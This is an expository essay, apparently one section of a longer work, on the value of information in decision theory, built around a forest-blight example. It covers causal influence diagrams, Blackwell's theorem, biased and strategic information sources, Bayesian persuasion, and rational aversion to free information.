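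Moral philosophers have a similar puzzle about objectives that concern everyone who ever lives. Suppose someone wants to maximize average welfare across all those lives and is deciding whether to have a child whose welfare would be 6. The child would raise the average if other lives average 4 and lower it if they average 8, so this person has a reason to pay for research on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Jeff McMahan raised this objection to average utilitarianism in 1981, and Derek Parfit put it in terms of the ancient Egyptians in 1984.

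Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023) consider a proposal to avoid the problem in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, which is to average welfare within each generation and then add up the averages. They reply that a woman in ancient Mesoamerica would then have to consider the welfare of her Egyptian contemporaries across the Atlantic, whom she could neither reach nor hear of. People today would likewise have to consider the welfare of any aliens in distant galaxies.

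In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson distinguishes two principles that could rule out such cases. Separability for outcomes requires that if one outcome is at least as good as another, it remains so when we add the same unaffected events to both. Separability for options applies the same requirement to risky choices. The square-root agent satisfies the first principle because it always prefers more local trees to fewer, however many distant trees there are, but it violates the second because distant trees change which local risks it will take. Wilkinson notes that, with some further assumptions, the first principle implies that the value of an outcome is the sum of the values of its parts. But the forest example shows that an agent can accept this and still let distant events affect its choices through its attitude to risk.

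Separability for options also has problems. Wilkinson recounts an argument by Jeffrey Russell that uses the St. Petersburg game, which pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on without limit. Bet H lets you play the game if a coin lands heads and pays nothing otherwise, and bet T does so on tails. The two are equally good. Now suppose that a distant place will receive whatever H pays. If you choose T, the total has the same distribution as the St. Petersburg game. If you choose H, the distribution is the same except that the 2 becomes 0. So T is better, even though we added the same distant payment to both bets.

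The argument needs unlimited payoffs and a distant payment that depends on the same coin as the bet. An agent that counts trees in finite forests can therefore ignore it, but someone whose objective has no upper limit may not be able to. Refusing to pursue tiny chances of enormous value doesn't help. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues that anyone who refuses must also let remote events, including some in ancient Egypt, affect how they rank their options.

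On the standard view, a utility function just describes what an agent wants, so there is nothing wrong with a square-root function. Vassend proposes that causal knowledge should often constrain whether the function is separable. For example, you might value a glass of orange juice independently of the medicine you are taking, until you learn that together they cause a nasty side effect. His condition requires the values of two things to add if they have no effects in common. Two forests that never interact seem to have none, so the square-root agent would violate the condition. But the agent could reply that the total number of trees is itself a common effect of both forests, so the proposal doesn't settle whether this agent is making a mistake.

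### Reading the answer off a graph

Often we know what influences what but not the exact probabilities or utilities. A causal influence diagram records only the influences, as arrows between chance events, decisions and utilities. Arrows into a decision show what the agent observes before making it. Here is the diagram for the two forests that share their weather:

```
distant survivors ← distant blight ← wet spring → local blight → local survivors ← spray
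```

In the diagram, "Spray" is the decision, and the survivors at each place are utilities. The agent's total utility is their sum, so drawing two utilities assumes that the total is additively separable.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a test for whether it could be worth observing an event X before a single decision, where X is not an effect of that decision.

1. Keep only the utilities that can be reached by following arrows forward from the decision. In the diagram, this leaves local survivors and removes distant survivors.
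2. Treat the decision, and everything else the agent observes before making it, as known.
3. Check whether any route still connects X to a remaining utility. If none does, X is worth nothing.

A route can follow arrows in either direction, and what the agent knows can open or close it. Where the route passes through an intermediate cause (A → B → C) or a common cause (A ← B → C), it is open unless the agent knows B. Where it passes through a common effect (A → B ← C), it is closed unless the agent knows B or some later effect of B. If every route between two quantities is closed, they are d-separated, and neither is evidence about the other given what the agent knows.

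News of distant blight may be worth something because there is an open route from distant blight, through the wet spring and local blight, to local survivors. With the numbers above, the news was worth two trees. The route is closed and the news is worthless if the agent already knows how wet the spring was or has inspected its own forest. If blight in the two forests had no common cause, there would be no route at all.

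Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a university that predicts applicants' grades. In their diagram, race influences which high school a student attends, and the school influences the grade. If the predictor already has the school as an input, adding the applicant's race doesn't improve its predictions. If the university leaves the school out, race can be a valuable input.

Learning of a common effect can make two independent causes relevant to each other. Suppose the forests are independent, each with a 30% chance of blight, and the agent has read a headline that at least one of them is blighted. The headline raises the probability of blight at home to 59%. News that the distant forest is healthy would now raise it to 100%, and news that the distant forest is blighted would return it to 30%. The agent would spray at 30%, 59% or 100%, so the news is still worth nothing. If the chance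 of blight at home had started at 10%, with the distant forest still at 30%, the headline would have raised it to 27%, and news of blight in the distant forest would have returned it to 10%. The agent would not have sprayed at 10%, so the news would have been worth about four trees.

An open route therefore means only that the news *could* have value. When an agent's utility is a function of the total number of trees, its diagram must have a single utility node with arrows from both forests. The distant forest then passes the test for both the square-root agent and the exponential agent, but news about it is valuable only to the square-root agent. The two agents differ only in the shape of their utility functions, which the diagram doesn't show.

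### How far the test can be trusted

Carey's thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), explains two properties that such a test can have. The test is sound if every observation it rules out is worthless in every decision problem with that diagram. It is complete if every observation it does not rule out is valuable under some choice of probabilities and utilities for that diagram.

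The test for a single decision is both sound and complete. Other researchers had already proved its soundness, and Everitt and colleagues gave the first correct proof of its completeness. For each diagram that passes the test, their proof builds a decision problem in which the observation has positive value. Showing that the observation is evidence about utility would not be enough, because evidence can change the agent's forecast without changing its best choice. In the simplest problem, the observation is a coin toss, and the agent receives one unit of utility if its decision matches the coin. It gets 1 if it sees the coin and 0.5 on average if it doesn't, so the observation is worth 0.5. When the open route passes through common effects, the agent has to combine several random bits, and without the observation it is missing one of them.

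*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends the result to agents that make more than one decision and remember whatever they have learned and done that is still useful. The method deletes any arrow that carries no useful information into a decision, then tests the remaining arrows again, because deleting one can make another useless. The order of deletion doesn't matter. If the arrow from a chance event remains at the end, observing that event is valuable in at least one decision problem with that diagram.

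The coin game no longer proves this, because an agent that will see the coin again before its final choice doesn't need to look at it earlier. Van Merwijk and colleagues use a harder game in which the early choice determines which of several hidden bits the agent sees later. The agent's final answer then reveals whether the early choice matched the coin.

The completeness result doesn't cover an agent's memory of its own past decisions. An agent that can choose its best first move in advance doesn't need to be reminded of it, but the test can still keep the arrow that represents this memory.

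The problem is harder for agents that forget things they still need. In *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, Carey, Lee and Evans (2024) describe an agent that sees a coin at its first decision and has to match it at its second, when it can no longer see or remember the coin. If the agent can see its first decision when making the second, it can use the first to record the coin, which raises its expected utility by 0.5. They prove that one condition of the strongest known test for such problems is necessary for a wide class of diagrams, but leave open whether the whole test is complete.

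None of these tests measures how much an observation is worth. In *What You Earn from What You Learn*, Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) use the structure of a decision problem to calculate the largest factor by which information could multiply the agent's expected utility, over all possible payoffs that are not negative. This limit is two for a buyer deciding whether to take a used car that may be good or bad. The original forest problem has the same structure, with two states and two acts, so a perfect report could at most double the agent's expected number of trees. With the actual numbers, it raises the expectation from 87 to 94, or by 8%. Berker and colleagues also prove that computing the limit for perfect information is NP-complete when there are many decisions, so no method is fast in every case unless P = NP. The computation is feasible if, at each decision, only a few possible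 situations look the same to the agent.

### Wanting to know and wanting to control

An agent that would give up nothing for news of a distant forest can still care about the forest, in the sense that it would give something up to change it. The value of control is the amount by which the agent's best expected utility would rise if it could set a variable itself. The agent whose utility is the number of trees gains nothing from news about the distant forest, which has either no trees or 10,000. But it would give up as many as 5,000 trees for the power to make sure that the forest stands.

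In other cases the two values are closer. In Carey's example, a player earns one unit for correctly guessing how a coin has landed. Seeing the coin is worth 0.5, and so is being able to place it heads up. In the original forest problem, the report on blight is worth seven trees, while the power to keep the blight out would be worth 13, because the agent would have 100 trees instead of an expected 87.

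The graphical tests for control and for information differ in which utilities they count. By a theorem in *Agent Incentives*, once we have deleted the useless arrows into the decision, controlling X can have value exactly when we can follow arrows forward from X to some utility in the diagram, even one that the decision doesn't affect. Distant survivors, which we had to remove when we asked about information, therefore count again. The agent's utility function includes concern for the distant forest throughout, but that concern doesn't change how much the agent would pay for news.

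An agent can also benefit from knowing about something it would gain nothing by controlling. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that recommends how much a user should eat to stay fit. Dirty gym clothes would be useful evidence that the user has been exercising, but dirtying them some other way would not make the user fitter. Similarly, an agent that counts only its own trees would give up two of them to learn about distant blight, but none to cure it.

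A high value of control doesn't mean that the agent will try to exert any control. In the 2019 paper's example, we may wish that gravity were weaker, but we can't do much about it. *Agent Incentives* therefore defines a narrower concept, the instrumental control incentive, which requires a path of arrows from the decision through X to a utility. No arrows lead from the agent's decision to the distant forest, so the agent has no such incentive there. Some agents would still pay to influence the *report* on a forest they cannot affect, because they treat their own choices as evidence. A curious agent would pay just to read the report.

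## Noisy, biased and hostile news sources

So far, the news service has always been right about the forest. Suppose instead that its report is correct with probability q, whether the forest is healthy or blighted, and that the agent knows q, the source's accuracy.

The agent was going to spray anyway, so only a report of health can change what it does. If it acts on that report, it saves 10 trees with probability 0.7q, when the report is right, and loses 40 with probability 0.3(1 − q), when the report is wrong. The service is therefore worth 7q − 12(1 − q) = 19q − 12 trees, as long as this is positive, which requires q to be above 12/19, or about 0.63.

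| Accuracy | Probability of blight after a report of health | Probability of blight after a report of blight | Value in trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 7 |
| 90% | 5% | 79% | 5.1 |
| 80% | 10% | 63% | 3.2 |
| 70% | 16% | 50% | 1.3 |
| 60% | 22% | 39% | 0 |
| 50% | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 20% | 63% | 10% | 3.2 |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 7 |

A source with 60% accuracy changes the agent's beliefs but can't bring the probability of blight below 20%, so the agent sprays whatever the source reports, and the source is worthless. Two such sources with independent errors are worth 0.6 trees together, because if both report health, the probability of blight falls to 16% and the agent doesn't spray.

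The last two rows of the table concern sources that are usually wrong. The agent takes their reports to mean the opposite, so a service that always gets the forest's condition wrong is worth the same seven trees as one that always gets it right. A source is useless only if its accuracy is between about 0.37 and 0.63. This symmetry depends on the forest having only two possible conditions. If it could also have beetles, a report that was always wrong would rule out one condition and leave two.

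### Sources that everyone would rank the same way

The 63% threshold would change if the agent had different losses or a different starting probability. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source is at least as good as another for every agent, whatever its losses and starting probability.

His answer relies on garbling, which means adding noise to a source's reports by a random process that doesn't depend on the true state. For example, if a source is 90% accurate and we reverse one in eight of its reports at random, its accuracy falls to 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8, or 80%. The source with 80% accuracy is therefore a garbling of the one with 90%.

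Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources*, state Blackwell's theorem as the equivalence of three conditions on sources P and Q:

- In every decision problem, an agent that conditionalizes expects at least as much utility with P as with Q.
- Q is a garbling of P.
- The beliefs that P may produce are a mean-preserving spread of those that Q may produce. This means that we can get them by spreading out each of Q's possible beliefs without changing its average.

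Garbling never helps, because an agent with the 90% source could turn it into the 80% source by rolling an eight-sided die and reversing the report whenever it rolled a one. Since the agent could also use the report unchanged, it can't be worse off with the better source.

The converse is harder to prove. Liang considers all the ways an agent can use a source to match its acts to the states. If Q is not a garbling of P, then Q allows some way of matching acts to states that P does not. There are payoffs that reward this way more than any that P allows, so an agent with those payoffs would prefer Q.

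Many pairs of sources can't be ranked in this way, because each is better for some agents.

### Why a little information can be worthless

Suppose the forest agent starts with a source that is right half the time and can buy more accuracy at a constant price per percentage point. The first 13 points are worth nothing to it, and each point after that is worth 0.19 trees. The 50 points needed for perfect accuracy are therefore worth seven trees, or 0.14 each on average. The agent should buy all 50 if the price is below 0.14 trees per point, and none if it is higher.

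The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that the first small amount of information can have a marginal value of zero. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) gives a simple explanation for agents with finitely many acts. As with the surveys we considered earlier, weak information may leave the same act best whatever the agent learns.

The marginal value can also be zero for an agent that can adjust its act by any amount. Suppose an agent must guess a number that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, may answer with any fraction, and loses the square of its error. A source with accuracy q is worth (q − 1/2)² to this agent. Any accuracy above one half has some value, but 60% accuracy is worth a hundred times as much as 51%. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (De Lara and Gossner, 2019) gives conditions for a zero marginal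 value that cover flexible agents like this one.

These results depend on how we measure the quantity of information. Whitmeyer measures it by how far a source is expected to move the agent's beliefs, and allows many definitions of distance. One is the average squared change in probability. By this measure, a survey that moves the forest agent's probability of blight from 30% to either 20% or 40%, with equal chances, contains 0.01 units of information. As we saw earlier, this survey is worthless. Another source also contains 0.01 units, but it proves the forest healthy one time in ten and otherwise raises the probability of blight to one third. It is worth one tree, since it saves the agent 10 trees one time in ten.

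Whitmeyer proves that if someone always picks the most useful source that carries a given amount of information, even a tiny amount has positive value, and each further equal amount adds no more value than the one before. If an adversary picks the least useful source, small amounts are worthless for almost every starting belief. In the forest, the only exception among uncertain agents is one that starts at exactly 20%, because any change in its beliefs could matter.

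The adversary can supply a lot of information before it becomes useful to the agent. A perfect report on the forest contains 0.21 units of information. A source that proves blight one time in eight, and otherwise leaves the agent thinking the chance of blight is 20%, contains a third as much (0.07 units) but is still worth nothing.

### When a biased source is better

A biased source makes one kind of error more often than the other. An alarmist, for example, always reports blight when it exists, but also reports it half the time when it doesn't. A denier never reports blight in a healthy forest, but reports only half of real blights. A neutral source is wrong a quarter of the time, whether or not the forest has blight.

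| | Value if blight is 30% likely | Value if blight is 10% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Alarmist | 3.5 | 0 |
| Neutral source | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| Denier | 1 | 2 |

At a 30% chance of blight, the agent plans to spray, so it needs to know when spraying is a mistake. The alarmist reports health only if the forest is healthy. It makes that report 35% of the time, saving 10 trees each time, so it is worth 3.5 trees. The denier reports health in every healthy forest, but also in half of the blighted ones. Following it saves 7 trees on average and loses 6, so it is worth 1 tree.

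When the probability of blight is 10%, the agent plans not to spray, and the ranking is reversed. The denier reports blight 5% of the time, always correctly, and each such report saves 40 trees. A report of blight from the alarmist would raise the probability only to 18%, so the agent would ignore it. In both cases, the best source is the one biased towards what the agent already plans to do.

The political scientist Randall Calvert makes this argument about political advice in *The value of biased information* (1985), which shows that rational decision makers may do best to consult advisers who share their leanings, even if biased advice is no cheaper and has no value in itself. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) explains that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser warns the decision maker of dangers in a way that a neutral adviser cannot. For example, if an enthusiast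 for a project advises against it, something is probably wrong with it.

But more bias is not always better. Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, model a policy maker who gets p + e from a project and zero from the status quo. The policy maker's known leaning is p, and e is an unknown effect, equally likely to be anywhere between −t and t. An adviser who knows e and has leaning a recommends the project if a + e is positive.

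Take p = 4 and t = 10. Without advice, the policy maker goes ahead and expects 4. The table shows what different advisers add.

| Adviser's leaning | Expected utility with advice | Value of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 0 |

The best adviser has the same leaning as the policy maker. A neutral adviser is only as good as one who leans twice as far as the policy maker. An adviser with a leaning below −2 opposes so many good projects that the policy maker ignores the opposition, while one with a leaning of 10 recommends every project. Letterie and Swank also consider a policy maker who must persuade a sceptical parliament. This policy maker may choose an adviser closer to parliament's view because that adviser's support is more convincing.

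Bias can even make a second report useful when an unbiased one would add nothing. In an exercise that Liang bases on work by Meyer, an agent guesses which of two equally likely states is true and gets one unit if it is right. One report with 75% accuracy gives it an expected 0.75. A second, independent report of the same accuracy adds nothing, because if the two disagree, the states are equally likely again. But suppose the second source is biased towards the first report, so that it always agrees when the first report is right and agrees half the time when it is wrong. Any disagreement then proves the first report wrong, and the agent's expected utility rises to 0.875.

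Choosing sources this way can harm public debate. Wing Suen (2004), in *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs*, argues that like-minded advisers who give simple recommendations will usually reinforce what their clients already believe, so opinions can polarize. Suppose two agents have the same healthy forest, but one thinks blight is 30% likely and the other 10%. The first consults the alarmist and the second the denier. Half the time, the alarmist reports blight and the first agent moves to 46%, while the denier reports health and the second moves to 5%. Their disagreement grows from 20 points to 41, although each chose the best source for its own decision.

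### Sources that want to influence the decision

The alarmist and the denier err at fixed rates, but a source with its own interests may choose what to report based on how the agent will respond. What the agent can learn then depends on whether the source can lie, whether it can hide evidence, and whether it can commit to a reporting method in advance.

In cheap talk, the sender gives up nothing by sending a message, and the agent can't check it. Suppose an inspector knows the forest's condition and wants trees to survive, but receives a commission on each spraying. If the commission is worth fewer than 10 trees to the inspector, they will report a healthy forest honestly, because spraying it would kill 10 trees. They will also report blight honestly, because they want a blighted forest sprayed anyway. The agent can therefore trust the report, which is worth the full seven trees. If the commission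 is worth more than 10 trees, the inspector would report blight in either case, so the report is worth nothing and the agent should ignore it.

An inspector who was paid to prevent spraying could be trusted as long as the payment was worth no more than 40 trees, because leaving a blighted forest unsprayed loses that many. Even a trustworthy inspector is useful only if the agent expects to hear the truth. If the agent ignores every message, the inspector has no reason to be honest.

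When there are more than two possible conditions, a source may be partly honest. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) shows that, under standard assumptions, the source reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. For example, suppose between 0% and 100% of a large forest needs treatment, with every share equally likely. The agent wants to treat exactly the right share. The surveyor knows that share but wants the agent to treat 10 percentage points more. Each one's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the share treated and the share they want treated.

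The agent can't believe exact figures, because the surveyor would add 10 percentage points to each one if it did. But it can believe the surveyor about whether the share is below or above 30%. The agent treats 15%, the middle of the lower range, if told "below", and 65% if told "above". When the true share is 30%, the surveyor wants the agent to treat 40%, which is halfway between 15% and 65%, so the surveyor is indifferent between the two reports. At lower shares it prefers 15% and at higher shares 65%, so it reports honestly.

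The reports could distinguish up to seven ranges if the surveyor wanted only one extra percentage point, but could not distinguish any if the surveyor wanted 25 or more. Crawford and Sobel show that when the two sides coordinate on the most informative way of communicating, the receiver does better the more similar their preferences are.

Advisers who share a leader's preferences may know less than more biased ones. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) studies a leader who can consult a loyal adviser with limited knowledge, a better-informed but more biased adviser, or both. As the informed adviser becomes more biased, the leader may first stop consulting the loyal one to keep the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader replaces the informed adviser.

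Some sources can withhold evidence but not fake it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces such models to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. Suppose an opponent of spraying holds a laboratory certificate that grades the blight as absent, light, moderate or severe. If the grade is "absent", the opponent will show it. An agent that sees no certificate can then rule out "absent", so an opponent with a "light" certificate will show it too, to keep the agent from assuming the blight is worse. By the same reasoning, the opponent will show a "moderate" certificate, and silence can only mean "severe". The agent therefore learns the grade in every case, even though the opponent would have liked to hide most of the grades.

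This reasoning fails if the source may have no evidence to show. Suppose the laboratory can only test for healthy or blighted and gets a result 60% of the time. An opponent of spraying shows a healthy result whenever there is one. The agent sees such a result 42% of the time and otherwise sprays as planned, so the opponent is worth 4.2 trees. An honest source with the same evidence would be worth the same, because the results the opponent hides would not have changed the agent's plan.

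A promoter of spraying shows only results that found blight. If the promoter shows nothing, the probability of blight falls to about 15%, so the agent doesn't spray and loses 40 trees if the laboratory missed a blight. The promoter is worth only 2.2 trees. The agent therefore prefers an opponent of its plan when sources hide evidence, although it preferred the alarmist, who favored its plan, when sources gave false reports.

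People often choose the less useful of two biased sources, even when they can see how each is biased. Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018) found this in an experiment where subjects chose between information sources with opposite biases. In some rounds the sources could send false signals, and in others they could fail to send a signal that would have revealed the truth. Charness and colleagues attributed the mistakes to the difficulty of working out how much a source is worth, even in a simple experiment.

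A source can also influence the agent by choosing in advance what to investigate. In an example from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor and a judge both think a defendant is 30% likely to be guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses the investigation but must report its outcome in full. A perfect investigation would lead to a conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor does better with one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones. Incriminating evidence then makes guilt exactly 50% likely, and the judge convicts 60% of the time, even though the judge knows the prosecutor designed the investigation to secure convictions.

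An opponent of spraying can do the same to the forest agent by committing to a test that reports "healthy" for every healthy forest and for 7/12 of blighted ones. The test reports "healthy" with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 7/12, or 87.5%. Blight is then 20% likely, which leaves the agent indifferent between spraying and not spraying. Like Kamenica and Gentzkow, we assume an indifferent agent does what the source prefers. The agent therefore leaves the forest unsprayed 87.5% of the time and expects to keep 88 trees in those cases. When the test reports blight, the agent sprays and keeps 80. On average it expects 0.875 × 88 + 0.125 × 80 = 87 trees, the same as without the test.

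No other test would prevent spraying more often, because the agent's probability of blight must still average 30% and the agent leaves the forest unsprayed only if that probability is 20% or less. The opponent gets all the benefit of the information, so this test is identical to the adversary's source with a third as much information as a perfect report.

The agent shouldn't pay for such a test, but it needn't avoid it either, unless it fears being swayed against its better judgment or has misjudged the test. If the test actually reported three quarters of blighted forests as healthy and the agent still believed the figure was 7/12, it would lose two trees on average by acting on the results.

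The opponent must also be able to commit to reporting the test's actual result. If the opponent could change the result after seeing it, every report would be "healthy", so the agent would learn nothing from it and would always spray, as it already planned to. A promoter of spraying would prefer to run no test, because the agent already plans to spray.

### When the agent doubts the source

In all these calculations, the agent knew how its source produced reports. Suppose it instead believes a source is 80% accurate when it is really 20% accurate. The agent expects to gain 3.2 trees by following the reports, but will actually lose 8.2 on average. Good's theorem doesn't rule out this loss, because it concerns the gain expected under the agent's own probabilities. *Learning News Bias* gives the example of someone who grew up watching Fox News and, because the channel is familiar, believes it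 is more neutral than it is.

Ignoring a good source is a smaller mistake than trusting a bad one. If the accuracy really is 80%, an agent that ignores the reports misses out on only the 3.2 trees.

If an agent assigns probability h to a source being 80% accurate and 1 − h to it being 20% accurate, following the reports gains an expected 3.2h − 8.2(1 − h) trees, which is positive only when h is above about 72%. When h is below about 28%, the agent gains by acting on the opposite of each report, and between these figures the source has no value to it.

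Immorlica and colleagues prove in general that a source of unknown type is exactly as informative as the average of the types it might be. At h = 50%, the average accuracy is 50%, so the reports are no more informative than a coin toss. If the agent knew the source's type, the reports would be worth 3.2 trees whichever type it was. The agent would therefore pay up to 3.2 trees to learn the type, even though the type alone gives it no information about the forest.

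The same problem affects anyone who reads a summary of many reports without knowing who wrote each one. Immorlica and colleagues calculate how many times as many reports such a reader needs to do as well as someone who knows the sources, in any decision between two possible states. They assume that every report points towards the truth or is uninformative, and that the samples are large. With an average accuracy of 75%, their formula gives a factor of at most 4.8, and with 51% it gives 101. (The factors of 8 and 200 in their discussion don't match the formula.) If some sources lie, the factor has no upper limit, because the false reports can cancel out the true ones.

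### How reports change trust

A report can change the agent's opinion of its source as well as its opinion of the forest. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, consider an agent that gives probability τ to the source working as described and 1 − τ to some alternative. After a report r, its trust becomes

τ × P(r if as described) / [τ × P(r if as described) + (1 − τ) × P(r if alternative)].

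Trust therefore rises only if the source as described was more likely than the alternative to send the report. For example, suppose an agent thinks a source is equally likely to be 80% or 20% accurate, and that the forest has a 30% chance of being blighted. It expects a report of health with a probability of 62% from the more accurate type and 38% from the less accurate one. Such a report raises its trust from 50% to 62%, and a report of blight lowers it to 38%. Neither report changes its probability of blight.

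Unexpected messages therefore create suspicion. Noor and Yang compare two texts asking for money, one from a relative and one from an acquaintance. The acquaintance's text is more likely to make us suspect a scam, because a real acquaintance would hardly ever ask.

An agent that completely trusts a source would care only about how much likelier a message is in one state than in another. For example, when working properly, one source might report blight in 80% of blighted forests and 20% of healthy ones, and another in 8% and 2%. A report from either is four times as likely if the forest is blighted, so a trusting agent would raise its probability of blight from 30% to 63%. But if there is a 10% chance that someone who wants the agent to spray has taken over the source and always reports blight, a report raises the probability to 56% with the first source and only 38% with the second, because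 the agent then thinks the second source is probably compromised.

Two agents can also draw opposite conclusions about a source from the same report. Suppose one thinks blight is 30% likely and the other 70%, and both think the source is equally likely to be 80% or 20% accurate. A report of blight lowers the first agent's probability that the source is 80% accurate from 50% to 38%, and raises the second's to 62%. Richard Suen (2025), in *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation*, shows that people who update correctly can stay divided even after a great deal of shared news if they are uncertain and disagree about how biased the news is.

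More reports from the same source may not help the agent determine whether a forest is blighted. If the agent thinks the source is equally likely to be 80% or 20% accurate, a good source reporting on a healthy forest is as likely to produce any given series of reports as a bad source reporting on a blighted one. A thousand reports of health would convince the agent that it faced one of these two cases, but the probability of blight would still be 30%.

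Comparing a report with the facts helps the agent judge the source. Suppose the agent inspects the forest after one report and finds that the source was right. Its trust rises to 80%, and it now expects the source to be accurate 68% of the time on average. If another forest has the same 30% chance of blight, the source's report on it is worth 0.92 trees. If the inspection shows that the source was wrong, trust falls to 20%, but the next report is still worth 0.92 trees because the agent can treat it as evidence for the opposite.

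## When the agent doubts how it will use the news

So far, the agent could doubt its source but was certain that it would respond correctly to any report. Good's proof depends on this certainty, because an agent that might fail to conditionalize might choose a worse act.

Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that an agent shouldn't be certain that it will conditionalize, even if it always does. Whether it will do so next time is a fact about the world, and a stroke or a software malfunction could prevent it. Psychologists have found that people ignore how rare a disease is when they interpret a test, and that they expect tails after a run of heads. Someone who knows of these findings has reason to expect similar mistakes from themselves.

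Certainty would also prevent the agent from learning that it was unreliable. Conditionalizing never raises a probability of zero, so the agent would still rule out a mistake after hearing that it had just taken a drug that causes such mistakes. There are good arguments that an agent *should* conditionalize, but they don't show that it should be sure it will. It can plan to conditionalize and still doubt that it will, just as a runner can doubt that they will finish a race they plan to finish.

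### A coin of unknown bias

In Neth's main example, someone is about to toss a coin twice, and Ann can bet on the second toss. She has no idea whether the coin is biased or which way. Whichever way the first toss lands, she should think the second has a 2/3 chance of landing the same way. She cares only about the expected amount of money. The table shows how much money she expects from each bet at different probabilities of being right.

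| | If right | If wrong | At 1/2 | At 2/3 | At 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small bet | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.9 |
| Large bet | +2 | −10 | −4 | −2 | 1.4 |

Without news, Ann can't expect more than zero. She can watch the first toss for free before she bets. If she conditionalizes, she will place the small bet on whichever side came up and expect 1/3. But suppose she thinks there is a probability e that she will overreact, become 95% sure of that side and place the large bet. She will then expect to win 1.4, but by her present standards the bet is worth −2. Watching the toss is therefore worth

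(1/3)(1 − e) − 2e = 1/3 − 7e/3.

This is negative if e is above 1/7, so Ann should then refuse free and relevant news. (Neth sets the inflated probability at 0.9, but the two bets tie there, so it must be slightly higher for Ann to prefer the large one.)

If the agent would gain nothing by using the news correctly, any doubt that it will do so makes the news worth less than nothing. In a simpler example of Neth's, Ann knows that a coin is fair and can bet on its second toss, winning 1 if she is right and losing 2 if she is wrong. The first toss is irrelevant to the second, but with probability e, watching it will make her 90% sure that the second will land on the other side. She would then take a bet that is really worth −1/2, so watching the first toss is worth −e/2.

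Neth proposes a more general formula for the value of information. For each report r, we list the acts the agent might choose after it and weight them by how likely the agent now thinks it is to choose them:

sum over r of P(r) × [sum over A of P(agent will choose A after r) × EU(A given r)] − best EU now

Here EU(A given r) uses the probabilities that the agent *should* have after r. If the agent is sure to conditionalize, this reduces to the standard formula.

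Neth proves that doubts of this kind never increase the value of information, and that an agent with any such doubt should refuse free news before some possible decision. Suppose a report should raise the agent's probability for some event to 50%, but might raise it to 80%. After the report, the agent might take a bet on the event that breaks even at 65%, which is a bad bet at 50%. Both results assume that the agent's mistakes are unrelated to which act is actually best. This rules out, for example, someone who does better by departing from conditionalization because they can foresee the future.

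The second result doesn't establish whether the agent will ever face such a decision. In the forest, overreacting to a source with 80% accuracy is harmless if the only options are to spray or not. The agent should spray after a report of blight but not after a report of health, and it would do the same if it took either report too seriously, so the source is still worth 3.2 trees.

The result changes if the agent also has the drastic treatment from earlier, which leaves 90 trees in a blighted forest but only 50 in a healthy one. Suppose the source is 70% accurate, which makes it worth 1.3 trees if the agent uses it correctly. It reports blight 42% of the time. After such a report, the agent should consider blight 50% likely and spray, which leaves 85 trees on average. If it panics and uses the drastic treatment instead, it can expect only 70. If the agent panics after a report of blight with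 probability e, the source is worth 1.3 − 6.3e trees, so the agent should refuse its reports if e is above about 21%.

### True reports that manipulate

Neth uses the argument to explain why people avoid accurate, free information. A blood test may show that a marker has risen but is still normal, and the patient may mistake a random fluctuation for a worrying trend. A teacher who knows a student's name may give too much weight to the student's last grade. Shareholders may avoid checking prices because they would be tempted to trade on small movements, which is a separate reason from the cost of checking we considered earlier. Neth admits that other explanations are possible, such as fear of bad news, and has no conclusive argument for this one.

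The argument also applies to a manipulator who tells only the truth. Suppose an opponent of spraying offers the forest agent genuine photographs of green trees. The agent knows that the opponent can take such photographs in every healthy forest and in three quarters of blighted ones. Seeing them should lower its probability of blight from 30% to 24%, so it should still spray. If the opponent has no photographs to show, the forest is blighted and the agent sprays as planned.

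The photographs can therefore only do harm. If they were certain to persuade the agent not to spray, it would lose two trees on average. If they persuade it with probability e, it loses 2e trees on average, so it should refuse to look however small e is. The agent also can't assume that e is the same for every source, because a manipulator can choose the photographs most likely to mislead it.

### Binding oneself to a rule

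Ann could avoid her problem if a computer placed the small bet for her on whichever side the first toss landed. She would then expect 1/3 however likely she was to overreact. If e is below 1/7, she should pay up to 7e/3 for the computer, which is the amount she would expect to lose by overreacting. If e is higher, she should pay up to the full 1/3, because without the computer she would refuse to watch the toss and expect nothing.

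Ahmed and Salow defend this as a general principle, which they call Conditionality. A rational agent will make its act depend on the answer to a question whenever it can do so freely. The agent can choose any form of dependence, including doing the same thing whatever the answer. It therefore keeps all its old options, and adding new ones can't make the best available option worse. The agent doesn't need to learn the answer.

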